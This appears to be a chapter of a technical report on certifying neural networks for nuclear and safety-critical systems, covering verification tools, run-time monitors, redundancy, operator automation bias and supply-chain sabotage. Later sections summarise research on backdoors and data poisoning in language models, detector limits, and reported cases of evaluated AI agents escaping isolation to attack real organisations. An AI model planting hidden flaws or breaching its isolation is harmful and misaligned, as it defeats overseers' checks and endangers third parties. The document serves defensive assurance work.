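A thermal fuse in a coffee machine contains a metal that melts and breaks the circuit if the machine overheats. If every sample in a few dozen tests melts within a degree or two of 230°C, and the heater is harmless below 300°C, those tests and a good understanding of the metal are strong evidence that the fuse will work. Engineers do not need a billion tests because they know which stress matters and can leave a wide margin.

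Independent protection also reduces the testing needed. By testing each of two devices about 3,000 times, engineers can support a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for each. If the devices fail independently, both fail together about once in a million, so about 6,000 tests replace the 3 million needed to support that figure directly. Butler and Finelli regard independence as a reasonable assumption for physical failures when the devices have good shielding and separate enclosures and power supplies. They found no comparable reason to assume it for separately written programs.

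Civil nuclear power has used similar reasoning. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines never allowed anyone to claim a probability of failure on demand below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. But the protection system of the Sizewell B power station had to achieve 1 in 10 million. Under that limit, a designer would need something other than the software to supply the remaining factor of 1,000. *Design for Validation* likewise recommends that the reliability of aircraft electronics should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately.

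Engineers mostly cannot use this approach on the learned component itself. They can overheat a fuse to test it under greater stress, but they do not know which inputs would stress a network more. The two-reading network, for example, correctly rejects some bad components but accepts worse ones. Engineers also cannot assume that two networks fail independently. They can still use the approach on the system around the component. If a fuse cuts the power whatever the network decides, the safety argument does not depend on the network having an extremely low failure rate.

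### Proving a property of a network

Neural network verification addresses a narrower question than testing, but it covers every input in a region at once. The user gives a verification tool the network, a range for each input, and a property the output must satisfy. The tool tries either to prove that no input in those ranges violates the property or to find a counterexample, which is an input that does. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

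For the two-reading network, the property could be that the score stays below zero whenever vibration and temperature are both between 0.9 and 1. A verifier would report a counterexample, such as 0.95 for both. If the developer removed the faulty neuron, the score would be 1 − vibration − temperature, which lies between −1 and −0.8 over the same region. The property would then hold for all of the infinitely many combinations of readings, something no number of tests could establish.

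Interval bound propagation, the simplest way to handle a whole region of inputs, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The bounds it produces can be far too wide. For example, suppose a network has one input between −1 and 1 and two identical hidden neurons, each of which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, so it is always 0.

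Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1. The interval method subtracts one range from the other without using the fact that both neurons receive the same input. It therefore allows for the first neuron being 0 while the second is 1, and for the reverse, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. If the property requires the output to stay below 0.5, the method cannot prove the property even though the network satisfies it.

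Dividing the region into smaller pieces helps, because the two neurons can differ less within each piece. Bounding each neuron's value with linear functions of the input also helps, because these functions preserve part of the connection between the neurons.

| Method | Computed range of the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals over the whole region | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals over ten equal pieces | −0.2 to 0.2 |
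| Straight-line bounds over the whole region | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Straight-line bounds after splitting the region at zero | Exactly 0 |

Splitting at zero works so well because each neuron then follows a single straight line in each half. Many modern tools combine straight-line bounds with splitting, and divide the problem further only where the bounds are too loose. This takes much less computation than cutting every input into small pieces. Cutting each of the test set's 16 readings into ten pieces would make 10 million billion combinations.

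A range that is too wide can make a tool fail to prove a true property, but it cannot by itself make the tool prove a false one. For a certifier, the first error is better than the second. A sponsor should still not describe a failed proof as a technicality, because the network may violate the property.

### From collision avoidance to the latest competition

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu became the standard test for these methods. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used it to demonstrate Reluplex, which adapted a classic algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it searches, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. One property in their set is that the network must not advise the pilot that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly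 ahead and approaching.

ACAS Xu has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. Checking one property originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each.

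The organisers ran 13 tools on the same problems, with a choice of equally priced computers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Almost a third of the problems involved tiny sentence classifiers, and without those it solved 91%. A problem counted as solved if the tool found either a proof or a counterexample, so a high share does not mean that the networks were safe.

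| Networks | Adjustable numbers in each | Problems | Solved by the winner | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 100% | 17 |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% | 33 |
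| A large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 0 |

The difficulty depends on a network's structure as well as its size. The tool solved every problem on the largest network, where some properties allowed only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller but have a more complicated structure. Large language models have the same general design as these transformers but are far larger. Even the largest network in the competition was about a fiftieth of the size of a language model with 7 billion weights.

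The shares also depend on which problems people submitted. For several sets, the proposers removed cases that a basic method could prove. They also chose time limits that fitted the competition's budget, so a programme office that could spend a month on one proof might do better.

The results are encouraging for a network as small as the test set's, which has 577 adjustable numbers. Its developer could try to prove that the network rejects every component with a supply voltage below 26 volts, whatever the other 15 readings are within stated limits. The developer could also try to prove that a worse temperature never turns a rejection into an acceptance. This requires comparing two runs of the same network, which the competition's new format for writing properties allows. The developer could repeat the proofs after each yearly retraining, although the other checks would still be necessary.

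### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool had 955 such results, many apparently caused by a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The winning tool had one, in a set of problems designed to catch unsound tools.

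Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. The organisers generally discover a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while no other tool proved more than 123. The proposers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose tools that report false proofs. ACT's results could be correct, but a certifier should not accept them on this evidence.

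As with AI-written proofs, a small independent checker would help. The competition's organisers eventually want to require tools to produce proofs that others can check. The need is more obvious with the second-placed tool, vibecheck, because its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It had no recorded errors, but a certifier would need evidence from more than one competition to trust it.

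Even a valid proof may not hold for the fielded system, because many verification methods treat a network's numbers as exact, while the computer rounds them. The errors are usually tiny, but a standard 32-bit floating-point calculation that adds 1 to 100 million loses the 1 completely. A network that contains a calculation like this may behave differently on the real processor than it does in the proof.

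The competition used to accept a counterexample that satisfied the specification only to within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers about the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began to require an exact match before a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof. They check this by running the network in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that borderline cases might give different results in another environment.

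A developer can reduce the problem of rounding error by proving a stronger property than the system needs. If the test set rejects a component whenever the score is below zero, the developer could prove that the score stays below −0.01, then show that rounding on the actual processor can never change the score by as much as 0.01. Some tools account for rounding in the proof itself. PyRAT's developers say that it does so for ordinary processors. A new processor or compiler may require a new check.

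### Properties nobody can write down

The most important property to prove about an early-warning classifier would be that it reports an attack if and only if the sensor data show a real missile. The proof would need a mathematical description, which nobody has, of every set of readings that a real missile could produce, in all weather and from every angle, and of everything that might resemble a missile.

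Researchers usually prove only that small changes to the pixels of a correctly classified image do not alter the network's answer. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by at most one step out of 255. A cloud or a different viewing angle changes an image far more than that. The two transformers also classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, so proofs about small changes would not have made them accurate.

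Training a network to withstand larger changes can reduce its accuracy. In one set of problems that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained for changes of two steps classified 84% of images correctly, and the winning tool could prove the answer safe from such changes for 66% of images. A network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps classified 57% correctly, and the tool could prove the answer safe for 35%.

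Another approach uses a second network to generate images, for example of a handwritten digit tilted by varying amounts. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the right answer for every image the generator can produce within a stated range. The best tools solved all 72 problems of this kind. This approach covers more realistic changes, but only those the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce a certain kind of cloud, the proof does not cover that cloud.

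Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the formal description used in a proof may not match the real product and its surroundings. By 2011 they were complaining that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor has little basis for quantifying confidence in a proof.

The test set has a milder form of the same difficulty. The developer can prove that the network rejects low voltages, but cannot write a property for the subtle faults that are the reason for using a network. To check that the network detects those faults, the sponsor still needs tests on real faulty components, which are limited in number.

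A proof also covers only a specified range of inputs. If the developer proved the voltage property for readings up to 40 volts, and a damaged sensor reports 55, the proof does not apply and the score could be anything. The program around the network should reject such a reading before the network receives it. This check takes a few lines of conventional code, which checkers can examine under the existing rules.

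## Limiting the harm a learned component can do

The check that rejects a 55-volt reading protects the test set whatever score the network would have given. Designers can likewise arrange the whole system so that a wrong output from the learned component cannot cause a safety violation. The proof then has to cover only that arrangement, which is usually conventional and much smaller than the learned component. The strongest arrangements depend least on how the learned component behaves.

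### Keeping the component away from dangerous actions

The strongest protection is to keep the learned component out of the path of every critical signal. In the test set, the network's score could go only to a planner who orders spare parts, while a conventional program decides which components to accept. A wrong score would then waste money or cause a shortage of parts. Encryption gives similar protection when a learned program chooses message routes. The program could still delay or lose an order, but it could not forge one.

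This works only while people keep to the arrangement. If technicians can see the network's score and start accepting doubtful components because the score is high, the network is influencing the decision again.

In a slightly weaker arrangement, the test set accepts a component only if it passes both the conventional limits and the network, so the network can reject a component but cannot accept one by itself. The conventional limits alone would have accepted every component that passes, so adding the network cannot let more faulty components into service, even if its weights are random numbers. It can still reject sound components, and if it rejects 2% of 5,000, technicians have 100 to retest or replace. The argument fails if someone later relaxes the conventional limits because the network seems to catch every fault.

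Blocking an action can also be unsafe. A component that can block the command to make a weapon safe could leave the weapon armed, and one that can block an authorised launch threatens the "always" requirement. The designer has to name the action that the component may block and show that blocking it is acceptable at every stage of the operation.

### A run-time monitor with a fallback

When a learned component has to act, for example by steering a vehicle, engineers can use a run-time monitor, a simple and separately verified component that overrides the learned one when it leaves set limits. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that Simplex combines an unverified controller with a verified backup. A monitor watches for an imminent violation, and decision logic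 chooses which controller's output reaches the machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that this limits a learned controller's authority without making the controller verifiable.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard for drones, covers ways to keep flight within safe limits when an aircraft contains "complex functions". Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a learned component as one of these functions.

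The monitor must switch to the backup early enough for it to work. Suppose a learned controller is steering an aircraft along a runway at 5 metres a second and must keep it within 10 metres of the centreline. If the aircraft veers off at 30 degrees, it travels 2.5 metres in the half second the monitor takes to react, then another 5 metres in the 2 seconds the brakes take to stop it. At that angle, half of the 7.5 metres is sideways movement, so the monitor must be set to trigger no more than 6.25 metres from the centreline. If rain doubles the braking time, the limit falls to 3.75 metres.

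Engineers could prove the monitor's few lines of code correct, but the aircraft's safety also depends on the assumed braking distance and the measured position. If the monitor gets the position measurement from the network that steers the aircraft, it will not detect that network's errors.

The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, which pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent, has perhaps the best operational record of any automatic override. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the figures may differ because they come from different years. The system corrects human pilots rather than a learned component, but it is still relevant because pulling up usually solves the problem whatever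 made the aircraft descend.

Trials with learned components have produced more mixed results. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts at one mission without a safety shield and 20 of 36 with it. In a repeat, it succeeded in 6 and 19. The shield roughly tripled the success rate, but the drone still failed almost half the time. In an automated driving trial, *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that most of the remaining failures came after the backup had taken over. The monitor had generally detected the problem, but the backup could not always recover in dense traffic.

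A sponsor should therefore report the monitor's detection rate and the backup's success rate separately. If a monitor detects 99% of dangerous situations and the backup resolves 90% of those, together they prevent only about 89% of the accidents.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes a collision-avoidance demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around another aircraft. A monitor predicted where both plans would lead and selected one. The engineers also tried a deliberately defective network, which is a good test of a monitor, but Cofer gives no success rates. He also reports an error of the kind a monitor would have to catch. A verification tool found that a Boeing collision-avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

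Engineers sometimes have no backup controller that they can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. In one case study, the method prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof of safety still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

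The Department of the Air Force requires a hardware watchdog timer on every processor that runs nuclear critical software. The timer can detect a program that has stopped responding, but not a learned component that gives a wrong answer on time. Such a component would also need a monitor that checks its answers.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

The taxiing monitor works because engineers can define the danger as a distance from the centreline. They cannot describe every faulty component this way, but they can check whether a set of readings resembles the training data.

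Checking each reading only against its own range can miss an unusual combination of readings. Suppose current and voltage rise together in the training data, with a correlation of 0.95. A component with both readings 1.5 standard deviations above average is fairly ordinary. If the voltage is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the current 1.5 below, the combination is very unusual, even though each reading is within its normal range. The Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure that accounts for correlation, is 1.5 for the first component and 9.5 for the second. The test set could send the second component to a technician without using the network's score.

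Camera images contain too many pixels for such a simple check. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) describes a statistical model that learns from simulations how the values inside a neural controller relate to its performance. In flight, a watchdog can use this model to warn that the controller is probably outside the conditions in which engineers validated it.

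Conformal prediction lets engineers set an alarm with a known limit on its average miss rate. They need a danger score and a collection of past failures. Suppose they have 50 failures and set the alarm to sound at the lowest score among them. If the next failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 51. The alarm misses it only if its score is the lowest, and the chance of that is 1 in 51, so the alarm will miss no more than about 2% of new failures on average. To limit the miss rate to 1 in 1,000, the engineers would need 999 failures.

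*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) trained its monitor on sets of 50 unsafe runs from simulated flight tests and tested it on 500 others. The measured miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. But it is guaranteed to stay there only if future failures resemble those in the training runs, and failures on unfamiliar inputs may not.

A monitor that is itself a learned component can fail for the same reason as the controller it checks. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) describes a monitor trained to recognise camera images that would eventually lead a taxiing aircraft off the runway. The simulated trial varied the time of day and cloud cover, and the monitor identified failures better than methods based on the controller's prediction errors or uncertainty. But it performed poorly on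 a runway with yellow lines, which its training data did not include.

### Redundant channels and shared failures

Adding a second channel is the weakest of these arrangements if both channels are learned. Suppose the system stays safe as long as either channel works, and each fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each channel's failures are shared, the probability is:

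0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051, or 51 in a million

Almost all of that comes from the first term, the shared failures.

| Share of failures that are common to all channels | Joint failures per million uses, two channels | Joint failures per million uses, three channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |

A third channel is therefore a poor investment unless the designers can first reduce the shared failures.

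Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that channels can fail together even if their developers never meet, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and no others. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 uses, as before. But even if the channels' errors on hard inputs are unrelated, both fail on one hard input in 100, or 100 times in a million uses.

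Models trained on similar data are likely to do badly on the same inputs. If two networks learn from the same 5,000 components, any kind of fault missing from that collection is new to both, and both learn from the same mislabelled examples. Buying the networks from different companies may not help much. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt common base models and evaluate their products with the same tests.

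Research that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites on AI-written programs supports this concern. Combining models gave less than half the reliability gain that independence would predict, and the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts. The programs were not safety systems, but a sponsor could use the same measure, which is the fraction of the gain expected from independent channels that voting delivers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls this redundancy effectiveness.

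Training networks to fail independently helps only partly. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested this with image classifiers and found a correlation between failures as low as 0.07, but only on the images the networks were least certain about. For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses, even that correlation would mean about 71 joint failures in a million uses. Failures were more strongly correlated when the networks were more confident, so agreement between two confident networks is weaker confirmation than it seems.

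A better second channel uses a different sensor and a different method. For the test set, that could be a conventional program that checks a physical quantity the network does not use. *GURU* reports that civil nuclear engineers likewise regard design diversity as the established defence against software faults common to identical copies, which they see as the main threat to redundancy.

Diverse components can still fail together if they share even a small part. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) examines a satellite catalogue in which two checking programs imported the same table of constants. No input could make them disagree about a status code, so their agreement on it provided no evidence that they were right.

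### Why early warning has no safe default

Most of these arrangements need a safe action to fall back on. For example, the test set can reject a component, and the taxiing aircraft can brake. The Department of the Air Force also assumes that a safe fallback exists for nuclear critical software, which must return to a known safe state and stop all critical signals if it detects a fault it cannot recover from.

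An early-warning classifier has no safe state to default to. If it reports an attack whenever the data look unfamiliar, it may contribute to an unintended nuclear war. If it reports no attack, leaders may learn of a real one too late to respond or warn anyone. If it shuts off, people must decide with less information and possibly only minutes to do so. In a crisis, they might even interpret the shutdown as a sign that an attack has begun.

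Redundancy also helps less here, because a second channel can reduce either false alarms or missed attacks, but not both. A majority vote among three channels can reduce both errors. If each channel independently makes either error once in 1,000 cases, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. If all three channels share 5% of their failures, the majority is wrong about 53 times in a million.

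The least harmful default is probably for the classifier to output "undetermined" and for leaders to rely on sensor data that it has not processed. How long they can take to study those data depends partly on whether their nuclear forces could survive an attack and still retaliate (a second-strike capability). Horowitz (2026) argues that states with more confidence in this capability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. Such a state could also wait more safely when its classifier is uncertain, although waiting would still endanger people in the path of a real attack.

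### The operator as a monitor

Sponsors often rely on a human operator to catch errors that the other protections miss. A reviewer should assess the operator like any other monitor, by asking how many wrong outputs the operator accepts, how many correct ones they reject, and how long they take. The Department of the Air Force already advises against designs in which a person must act to prevent a critical signal, such as a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator presses a switch.

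Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment, which tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from an earlier nine-country survey, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes.

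Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct. They measured automation bias only in the easier trials, where participants could check the answer themselves.

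When the AI advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of trials (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and civilians in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. If a system erred once in 1,000 uses and an operator accepted 8.3% of its wrong outputs, 83 errors would get through per million uses. The operator's review would reduce errors only twelvefold, on a task where the operator could see the evidence.

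The true improvement may be smaller. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers seem to have included cases where the participant's first answer already matched the wrong advice, so no switch was possible. If cadets started with the right answer 77% of the time, as in the practice round, they gave up about 11% of their right answers. For civilians, who scored 52% in practice, the figure would be about 35%. But 52% on a two-way choice is hardly better than guessing, so following advice may have been sensible for them.

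Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably includes many trials in which people kept an answer that was already right, so it is weak evidence of distrust. Distrust can still be dangerous. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise on nuclear command systems in which players had more confidence in human advisers than in machines.

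The experiment did not test a system's failure to raise an alarm, which is how an early-warning classifier would miss an attack. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing any advice, but an operator who waits for an alert may never form an independent view.

Kahn and colleagues did not directly test a remedy, but their study offers some evidence about training. The West Point cadets' training may explain why they did better than the civilians, but the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the civilians took the test three years earlier. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the study suggests training could be effective, but that cadets are probably not representative of the wider military.

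Telling operators how thoroughly a system was tested has a clearer effect on their behaviour. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Trusting a well-tested system more is generally reasonable, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A reassuring test record could therefore make operators less likely to question an error.

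The best-supported remedy for misplaced trust is to make operators check the output against other information. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found this more effective than other design measures. According to the review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase such trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people made more errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Operators of a very reliable classifier may therefore need regular drills with planted errors, as reviewers of AI-written reports do, so that they practice disagreeing with it.

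## Guarding against sabotage and controlling updates

A drill with planted errors shows whether operators catch the kinds of error that evaluators thought of. The NSCCA also has to allow for a hostile developer, who would choose an error that operators and testers are unlikely to notice. The Department of the Air Force requires the checking team to verify that the system performs only authorised functions, when authorised, "and nothing else".

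The small network in the test set produces one score, and a page of C turns that score into "accept" or "reject". By reading the C, checkers can establish that the network has no way to send a message or start a signal. But they cannot establish by reading the weights that the network never accepts a faulty component that a saboteur has chosen, so they also have to examine where the weights came from.

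### What the checkers have to account for

In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* says the guidance covers six parts of the supply chain: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. The table adapts that list to a learned component in a nuclear system.

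| What a saboteur could alter | Available control | Limit of the control |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provenance records of who took and labelled each reading | An insider can enter a false label under their own name |
| Pretrained weights | Signed weights from a known supplier, or training from scratch | A signature identifies the signer but says nothing about hidden flaws |
| Training code | Independent retraining | Retraining reproduces any flaw in the inputs that the developer supplied |
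| Hardware | Protected purchasing, an isolated network, and a second make of processor for comparison | Isolation does not stop insiders, and two makes of processor may share a design |
| Later updates | Signed transfer and a new check of each version | An old version with a known fault still has a valid signature |

The Department of the Air Force requires the developer and the NSCCA team to keep their source code in a system that records who made each change, so that no one can later deny making a change. If the developer keeps the labels for 5,000 components in the same system, checkers can trace each label to a technician. This discourages sabotage by insiders and helps investigators, but it does not show that a label is correct.

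Suppose an insider has altered 20 of the 5,000 labels. If checkers remeasure 300 randomly chosen components, they have about a 71% chance of including at least one of the 20. At five minutes each, two technicians could remeasure all 5,000 in about five weeks, if the components still exist.

Nobody can do this for the text that trains a language model. If 200 documents in a collection of 100 million are malicious, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 2% chance of containing one. A bigger collection does not dilute the attack either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionately more text. The number of malicious documents an attacker needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest collection was about 43 times the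 size of the smallest.

A digital signature protects the weights after training. The developer computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has changed the file since. The Department of the Air Force generally requires encryption, signatures or a similar method when critical software travels outside the weapon system's immediate control. While running, the software must return to a safe state if it detects an unauthorised change to its executable code. A developer who stores the weights as data could argue that this last rule does not cover them, so a sponsor should apply it to the weights too. These measures do not help if a saboteur working for the developer alters the weights before anyone signs them.

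### What testing cannot find

Even extensive testing of the finished network cannot always make up for weak records. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a hostile trainer can plant a hidden flaw in any classifier. A tester who can only submit inputs has no feasible way of finding even one on which the altered and original versions differ, but someone with a secret key can trigger the flaw at will. The proof assumes that forging a digital signature is infeasible, as does much of computer security.

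Access to the complete network and its training data does not always make a backdoor detectable. The 2022 paper proves this for two simple types of network, under less familiar assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to other models, assuming that training normally ends with a step that obfuscates the model. A certifier could reject a model that has been through such a step.

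These proofs concern what becomes infeasible as problems grow, but a verification tool may still cover every input to a very small network. If the checkers prove that the test set's network rejects every component with a supply voltage below 26 volts, no planted flaw can make it accept one, as long as the readings stay within the proof's limits. A saboteur would presumably choose one of the subtle faults that nobody can write a property for, though.

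One response, from the 2022 paper itself, is to verify the training instead of the finished model. An honest trainer could prove mathematically that it had run the agreed procedure, though this would take considerable extra computation. The random starting numbers would have to come from the checkers or from a process that no single party controls. Independent retraining needs the same precaution, because if the developer supplies the starting numbers, a flaw that depends on them will reappear in the retrained copy and the two sets of weights will match bit for bit.

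Another reply concerns planted flaws whose trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels in its training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that any procedure able to teach a network this condition from labelled examples could also teach it to a defender, with no more examples than the attacker used. In experiments on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every planted flaw that worked for the attacker. But the defender needs full access to the model and examples known to trigger the flaw, and such examples may not exist until someone has used it. The argument also doesn't cover flaws that reach the model by other routes, such as the random numbers used in training or direct changes to the weights, and a hostile developer could use either.

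Some flaws can be removed without being found. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds on an older method for correcting programs. In a simplified example of that method, a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last three digits, but a saboteur has made it wrong for 1% of inputs. To get the answer for 412, a user picks a random number below 1,000, such as 305, runs the program on 305 and on 717 (the sum of 305 and 412), and subtracts the first answer from the second, adding 1,000 if the result is negative.

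Each question by itself is random, so the saboteur cannot target 412, and the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. If the user repeats this 11 times and takes the most common result, the chance of an error falls below 3 in 100 million. The method works because multiplication has a regular structure. The published proofs likewise cover tasks whose true answers lie close to certain regular functions, such as linear functions and polynomials, and an engineer who knew that a task had this structure might not need a network for it.

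Practical detectors have had some success. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme in which teams competed to find planted flaws. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights worked best on smaller models, when the teams had other models for comparison. Checkers could train hundreds of comparison networks the same size as the test set's network with little computing power. Oversized networks doing simple tasks gave more room to hide a flaw, which is a good reason to choose the smallest network that can do the job.

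The programme's results also show why a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has not been sabotaged. Four detectors that had been perfect on one set of language models did worse when the planted flaws worked less reliably, and the worst result was little better than guessing. In another round, the difference between sabotaged and untampered models was small. Some untampered models had accidentally learned shortcuts that looked like sabotage. Even after finding a planted flaw, the teams could not be certain they had removed it completely.

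### Commercial models

The Department of the Air Force's rule on hiding a purchase's nuclear purpose from the supplier covers only compilers and similar tools that translate source code into machine code. The checkers do not have to verify compliance if the developer manages those tools under a supply chain risk plan. The rule does not cover a commercial AI model that proposes designs for a test vehicle, but the reason for it still applies, because a supplier can target only a customer it knows about.

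The laboratories could not get the model that helped design Aires Tide anonymously, because the vendor's team spent most of a year at Los Alamos loading it onto a classified computer. The vendor therefore knew the customer, the computer and at least the general purpose. If the special safeguards in the laboratories' copy involved different weights, the laboratories could not check that copy by comparing it with the one other customers use.

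An open arrangement also has advantages, since the government can vet the vendor's staff and question them about the model. According to Williams in War on the Rocks, only the US government can see what the model produces on the laboratories' isolated computers. Isolation also prevents the vendor from altering the model remotely. But it does not remove a flaw that was already in the weights, and the input that triggers the flaw could arrive in ordinary data. The main safeguard is therefore to check the model's outputs with other methods, as the laboratories did with simulations and flights.

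In 2026 the NNSA, working with Amazon Web Services, authorised its first cloud environment for processing secret and restricted data. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the environment will support the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative that applies AI to scientific and national security research. The authorisation is not a nuclear certification of any model that runs there, and a sponsor should not present it as one.

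The Air Force Safety Center may also disqualify tools or vendors from nuclear critical software development based on threat data. An office that depends on a single vendor's model should know what it would use instead.

### Agents that exceed their scope

An AI agent, a model that can run commands and pursue a task over many steps, can exceed its authority even if nobody has sabotaged it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July. Anthropic disclosed similar breaches, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026).

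These incidents are relevant to any proposal to let an agent manage a laboratory's computers or reroute messages. Checkers would have to show that the agent's permissions prevent it from doing anything unauthorised, and test its isolation instead of accepting a description of it. Reese and colleagues did not evaluate agents, so their detectors provide no evidence about how safe agents are. The incidents have little bearing on the test set's network, which can only produce a score and cannot run commands.

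### An update procedure

Each update gives a saboteur another opportunity. It also makes some of the earlier evidence obsolete, even if everyone involved is honest. A programme office could handle an update in four steps:

1. Record what changed, including anything outside the software, such as a new sensor or a new supplier of components.
2. Identify the evidence that no longer applies.
3. Repeat the tests and proofs behind that evidence, using cases the developer has not seen.
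4. Before release, rehearse a return to the last certified version.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Tests on real components, proofs, and the comparison with a retrained copy | All of these, although the review of unchanged C code still stands |
| New processor or compiler | Timing, rounding and the rebuilt program | An NSATE or NSCCA focused on the effects of the move |
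| Rebuild from unchanged source | The earlier bit-for-bit match | Regression tests, with evidence that the critical software is identical |
| New supplier of components, same software | Error rates measured on the old supplier's components | Tests on the new supplier's components |
| New version of an AI tool used in certification | The tool's measured error rate | A test with planted errors |

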